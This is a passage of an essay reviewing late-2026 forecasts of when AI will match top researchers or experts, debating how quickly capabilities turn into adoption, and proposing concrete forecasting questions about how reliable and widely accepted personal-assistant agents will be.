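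Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd notes that most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. They seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would learn to solve hard problems, but not how quickly it would change everyday life.

Even careful forecasters are right only about half the time over short periods. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of the year-ahead predictions it made between 2018 and 2025. It counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Without a probability for each prediction, we can't tell whether the forecasters were overconfident, but the record is a reason not to build plans around any single date.

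### Current forecasts and the methods behind them

The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The group defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. It also gives a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, though the group itself is calling for a pause.

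As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected the AI researcher sooner than his colleagues, gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. That matches METR's central estimate: if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues then worked out a date in several ways.

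| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each point on Epoch AI's capabilities index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
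| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's earlier model and keep only the runs that match METR's finding | February 2027, or later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May |

The dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because several of the methods rely on evidence from the same few months at one company. If METR's estimate, which has a wide margin of error, is too high, most of the dates would shift together. The last method is also weak because its surviving runs are unusual ones from a model that had just made a bad forecast. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November, and Lifland and colleagues couldn't determine why the forecast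 was wrong.

Their dates have also moved a lot, both earlier and later. When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was the year its writers thought most likely for human-level AI, though their medians were later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. By April, Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group stopped relying only on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but anyone using the November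 dates should expect them to move again.

Other forecasters also shortened their timelines that month, though not always by as much. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

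The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a date decades later. In April and May 2026 it asked when a majority of its own members would agree that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, exists. To qualify, an AI system on sale to the public must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the experts give even odds of it happening by about 2057.

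Some of the gap comes from different definitions. The panel's AGI has to master every desk job and be affordable, whereas a superhuman AI researcher has to do one kind of job at one company. The panel also answered six months before METR's assessment. But its members have a record of underestimating how fast AI improves. They expected the longest software task that a model could complete 80% of the time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May.

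### The argument that adoption lags

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slower change. It separates stages that forecasts often merge: researchers develop a more capable model, companies turn it into reliable products, and then people and organisations change how they work. Benchmarks mostly measure the model. The later stages have their own limits on how fast they can go, particularly where mistakes have serious consequences, because developers have to learn about failures from cautious real-world use. Self-driving cars, for example, gave impressive demonstrations many years before anyone could hire one without a driver.

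Kapoor's later work with Rabanser found that accuracy was rising much faster than reliability, which supports the part of the argument about products. People can benefit from a more accurate chatbot right away because they can ignore its bad answers, but someone who delegates an errand to an agent doesn't see a mistake until the agent has acted on it.

Many economists expect the same lag. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how the US economy would change. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. But the median respondent in every group predicted annual growth of 2.5%, only half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecasts. One economist pointed out that the median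 manufacturer took 50 years to switch to electricity, and expected AI to spread faster but still gradually. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long run more because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy than because they had different views of how soon it would arrive.

Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in July 2025 that a worker can start using a chatbot without waiting for an employer to reorganise. Later figures give them some support. According to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that people would use generative AI in 4% of US work hours in 2025. Todd puts the actual share at 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026,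 but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Still, 5.7% of hours is a small share three years after ChatGPT's release, and it includes hours in which AI only assisted with the work.

A stronger reply is that a sufficiently capable agent could avoid much of the delay. Factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, but nothing has to be rebuilt for an agent that can use a website as a person does. A personal agent should spread especially easily because one person can decide to try it in an evening. Muse's first six weeks fit this reply well.

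Amazon's response to Muse fits it badly, because Amazon shut Muse out even though Muse could operate its website. A personal agent has to deal with shops, banks and regulators, which change slowly, and greater intelligence won't by itself make a company let it in. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger about how quickly the rest of the world will accept personal agents than about how quickly people will try them. The argument also applies to users who have tried an agent but aren't ready to stop checking its work, though revenue and account numbers don't show how many such users there are.

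### What a forecast about a butler would have to ask

A superhuman AI researcher would work for a company that owns the computers, grants every permission and wants it to succeed. It could rerun a failed experiment. A butler often gets only one attempt, and it works with accounts that belong to other companies, for a user who may not have thought through what they have allowed. An AI could pass the AI Futures Project's test for a researcher in 2027 while Indiana's rules on automated calls still stopped it from phoning a garage.

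AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks should be able to do a private secretary's work, including learning a user's habits and judging when to interrupt. It would still need access and its user's trust, and it might be expensive. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows AGI to cost five times as much as human labour, so such an agent could cost as much as five human assistants.

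A useful butler might also arrive well before AI like that. Karger and colleagues' survey puts "topping up your online grocery cart" in its scenario of slow AI progress by 2030, and surpassing all clerical workers in its rapid one. Respondents were told to count an ability only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as a person, and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also rates capability and adoption separately. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* describes a set of questions on the forecasting platform about how automation will affect particular occupations. A typical question had 27 active forecasters on 5 December, according to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. However, forecasts about jobs don't show whether people can hand over their own errands.

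Questions like these would come closer, each with a deadline at the end of 2028.

| Question | How to settle it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will an agent complete 95% of personal tasks correctly on all five of five attempts? | A new simulated computer like the one in MyPCBench | 62% is the best published score for single attempts |
| Will an agent run 300 real errands without a mistake that its users miss? | An independent audit of every errand | No published trial |
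| Will users welcome nine in ten of an agent's unprompted actions? | Ratings from the people it serves | About 72% for the best model in the HALO study, from annotators judging for imaginary users |
| Will nine of the ten largest US online shops let customers' own agents check out? | Test purchases | Walmart welcomes agents; Amazon blocks several |
| Will a large company compensate users for its agent's wrong purchases? | Its published terms | Terms usually limit liability; Muse's wallet offers free returns on some goods |
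| Will an agent pass half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index? | Human evaluators, as now | 15.8% |

A trial of 300 errands would be informative because an agent that made such a mistake in 1% of errands would have only about a 5% chance of finishing without one. Four people who each delegated twenty errands a week could complete the trial in a month. The audit would take the most work, since someone would have to look for omissions as well as errors.

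Forecasters could answer each question twice, once overall and once assuming that AI has already replaced the best human researchers, as Karger and colleagues' respondents did for the economy. That assumption would probably raise the odds for the five attempts sharply. If it hardly changed the odds for the ten shops, the forecasters would be expecting faster AI research to do little to bring that part of the butler's job closer.
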